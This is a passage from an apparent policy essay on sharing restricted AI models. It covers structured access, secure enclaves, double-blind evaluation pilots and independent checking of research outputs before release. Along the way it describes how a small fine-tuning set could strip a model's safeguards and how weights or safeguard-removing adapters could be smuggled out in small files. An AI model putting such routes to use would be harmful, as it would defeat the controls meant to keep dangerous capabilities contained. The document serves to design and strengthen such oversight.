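| The file stays inside and others query it there | Fine-tuned and distilled models | Developers host models that customers have fine-tuned, but there is no known case with an independent output check |
| The file goes only to recipients under equal controls | Adapters, sensitive datasets | Yes for models trained on medical records, but apparently not between enclaves for restricted weights |
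| The file leaves after testing | Files with little marginal capability | OpenAI did this with its own model, but apparently nobody has with an outside researcher's derived model |
| Only code and results leave | Evaluations | Yes, in several pilots, but they did not test the release of derived models |

Keeping the file inside is a form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system, usually through a cloud service. Bucknall and Trager developed the idea into a proposal for a "research API", a connection through which researchers' programs would send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Researchers could use it to fine-tune models, see the probabilities of possible answers and compare models of different sizes. Old versions would stay available so that researchers could repeat earlier experiments.

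Carter and Butchello would let more people query a biology model than download it. At the highest risk level, only someone with a specific project that needs the model could have a complete copy, but anyone with a verified identity and a good reason could query it. The host could watch for unusual patterns of requests and screen the data people use for fine-tuning. This would require funding for computing, staff and legal advice that continues after the original project ends.

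After publishing the framework, NTI planned to define the risk levels more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to offer tiered access to the biological data and AI tools on its pandemic preparedness platform. Either platform could be a good place to try an output check on derived models.

Sending a file to recipients under equal controls avoids the cost of permanent hosting, but every copy adds risk. If each of 40 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 33%. Hurel and colleagues cite the LLaMA leak as an example of what can happen when protection is inadequate. For biology models at the two highest risk levels, Carter and Butchello want licences to forbid recipients from sharing the model. Another research group would then have to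 get the derived artifact from the original holder, or use it inside an enclave that the holder trusts.

Releasing a file after testing gives other scientists the most freedom, but it is the only one of the four designs in which a mistake is completely irreversible. This design makes sense for a file that adds little to what is already public or would not help anyone cause harm.

### What the remote pilots tested

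The design in which only code and results leave has the longest track record, thanks largely to OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the PySyft software. In the process that OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes, a researcher proposes a question, the system's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the system.

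The first trials concerned social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* says they grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that outside researchers studied the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, using differential privacy to protect users. Only four researchers took part, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website.

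In 2024, OpenMined then ran a test on an AI model with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the set-up, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own. The test dataset had five rows.

Google DeepMind went much further in August 2026, when it announced an evaluation in which both the model's weights and the test questions were secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this a double-blind evaluation. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions were secret because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, and Singapore's AI safety institute.

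They used a hardware enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. (Despite the similar name, a secure data enclave doesn't need this hardware.) Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. One side starts the hardware enclave, and both check a signed record of the software running in it.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code needed to run them.
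3. Each side reviews the other's code. If part of it is secret, software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved operations that can't send data out.
4. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and the agreed result goes to one or both of them.

The encryption slows the computer by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took up most of the effort. The pilot fell short of its design because some of Google's code was proprietary and AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what was running, so the arrangement required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests.

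Double-blind evaluation differs from output checking because the model's holder can't read what leaves. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the evaluators' questions nor the model's responses. Google protected itself by approving the code in advance. That is reasonable for a test with a fixed number of questions, but it would be a poor way to release 10 million worked solutions, because the approved code could produce excellent training material that nobody at Google had read. A holder could reduce this risk by limiting the size of the result or releasing only scores.

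### Who checks research on a company's own model

Checking derived artifacts requires a combination of skills that few people have. A statistician can learn to check tables with a manual and some practice, but someone assessing a biology model needs to understand machine learning, laboratory work and how people might misuse both. OpenAI brought in SecureBio for some of its tests. An enclave would probably need a panel of outside experts and would have to give them enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats time as a separate requirement from access to the model and information about it.

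A bigger problem is that the checker may not be independent. A statistical agency usually has little reason to care whether a regression on its data finds that smaller classes help children, but an AI company cares a great deal about research on its own model. Suppose a university group with access to restricted weights discovers that 40 training examples are enough to remove the model's safeguards. The company has a legitimate reason to keep the examples inside the enclave, because they could help an attacker. But the finding is also embarrassing, and customers and regulators ought to know about it. If the company is the checker, it can refuse the whole paper on safety grounds, and outsiders can't tell whether safety was the real reason.

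Several proposals would give some of this power to someone else. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide which outside projects get access, or that a trusted third party could act as an intermediary between companies and researchers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends an independently mediated access programme. These proposals mainly concern who gets access, but the same body could also check outputs before researchers take them out.

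The company still needs some protection, because it bears much of the loss if an independent checker wrongly releases its weights. A sensible compromise would let the company keep a veto over complete weights, adapters and large datasets. For scores, graphs and written conclusions, it could only ask the independent checker to withhold something, and it would have to ask within a fixed time and give a reason from an agreed list, such as private data or dangerous instructions. The list would exclude embarrassment and competition. In the example, the 40 training examples would stay in the enclave, but the group could publish the finding that a small amount of training removes the safeguards.

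The independent body should also keep refused files and publish how many requests each company opposed and why. Otherwise researchers may avoid awkward subjects because they expect a refusal, and the checking records would not show this.

None of this makes the body fully independent, since the company can still end the programme. A permanent checker would also be more credible with funding that no single company could withdraw. Google supported the work by Hurel and colleagues, and about half of the *Double Blind Evals* authors work for Google, though that doesn't make their conclusions wrong.

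### Whether the check is worth having

Output checking has a good reputation in statistics, so a release certificate might persuade people that a model is safe when the checker has only tried and failed to make it dangerous. The enclave can reduce this problem by publishing what it tested, how much it spent on malicious fine-tuning and which public models it used for comparison. A description such as "no more than five points better than the best public model in November 2026" is more accurate than "safe" and much less reassuring.

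Dishonest researchers are a related concern, because a leading model may be valuable enough to smuggle out. The model's size helps the checker, since a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format. Under OpenSAFELY's limit of 16 megabytes per file, a complete, uncompressed copy would fill about 875 files. Small files can still contain an adapter that removes safeguards or a few thousand useful answers, so a size limit is better at preventing theft of the weights than at preventing misuse.

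Cost is a more practical objection. Carter and Butchello found in their interviews that smaller organisations already struggle to pay for hosting, legal advice and staff to verify users. If each research group had to pay for its own capability tests, only rich universities could publish models. The holder of the weights could pay instead, as part of the cost of restricting them. Most papers wouldn't need these tests, and an enclave could host a model by default and test it for release only if other scientists wanted their own copies.

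The check would also achieve little where public models are nearly as capable as the restricted one. On most of the biology tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, another open model already scored about as well. A university that spent months getting permission to release a slightly better model would waste its own time and the checker's. In such cases the holder should ask whether to restrict the weights at all.

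The gap between restricted and public models varies by subject, though. A biology model trained on unpublished laboratory results may be years ahead of any public model on one dangerous task, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Expensive checks make the most sense for a model like that. For a general chatbot whose abilities are close to those of public models, the holder could release most derived artifacts after checking them for private data and copied weights.
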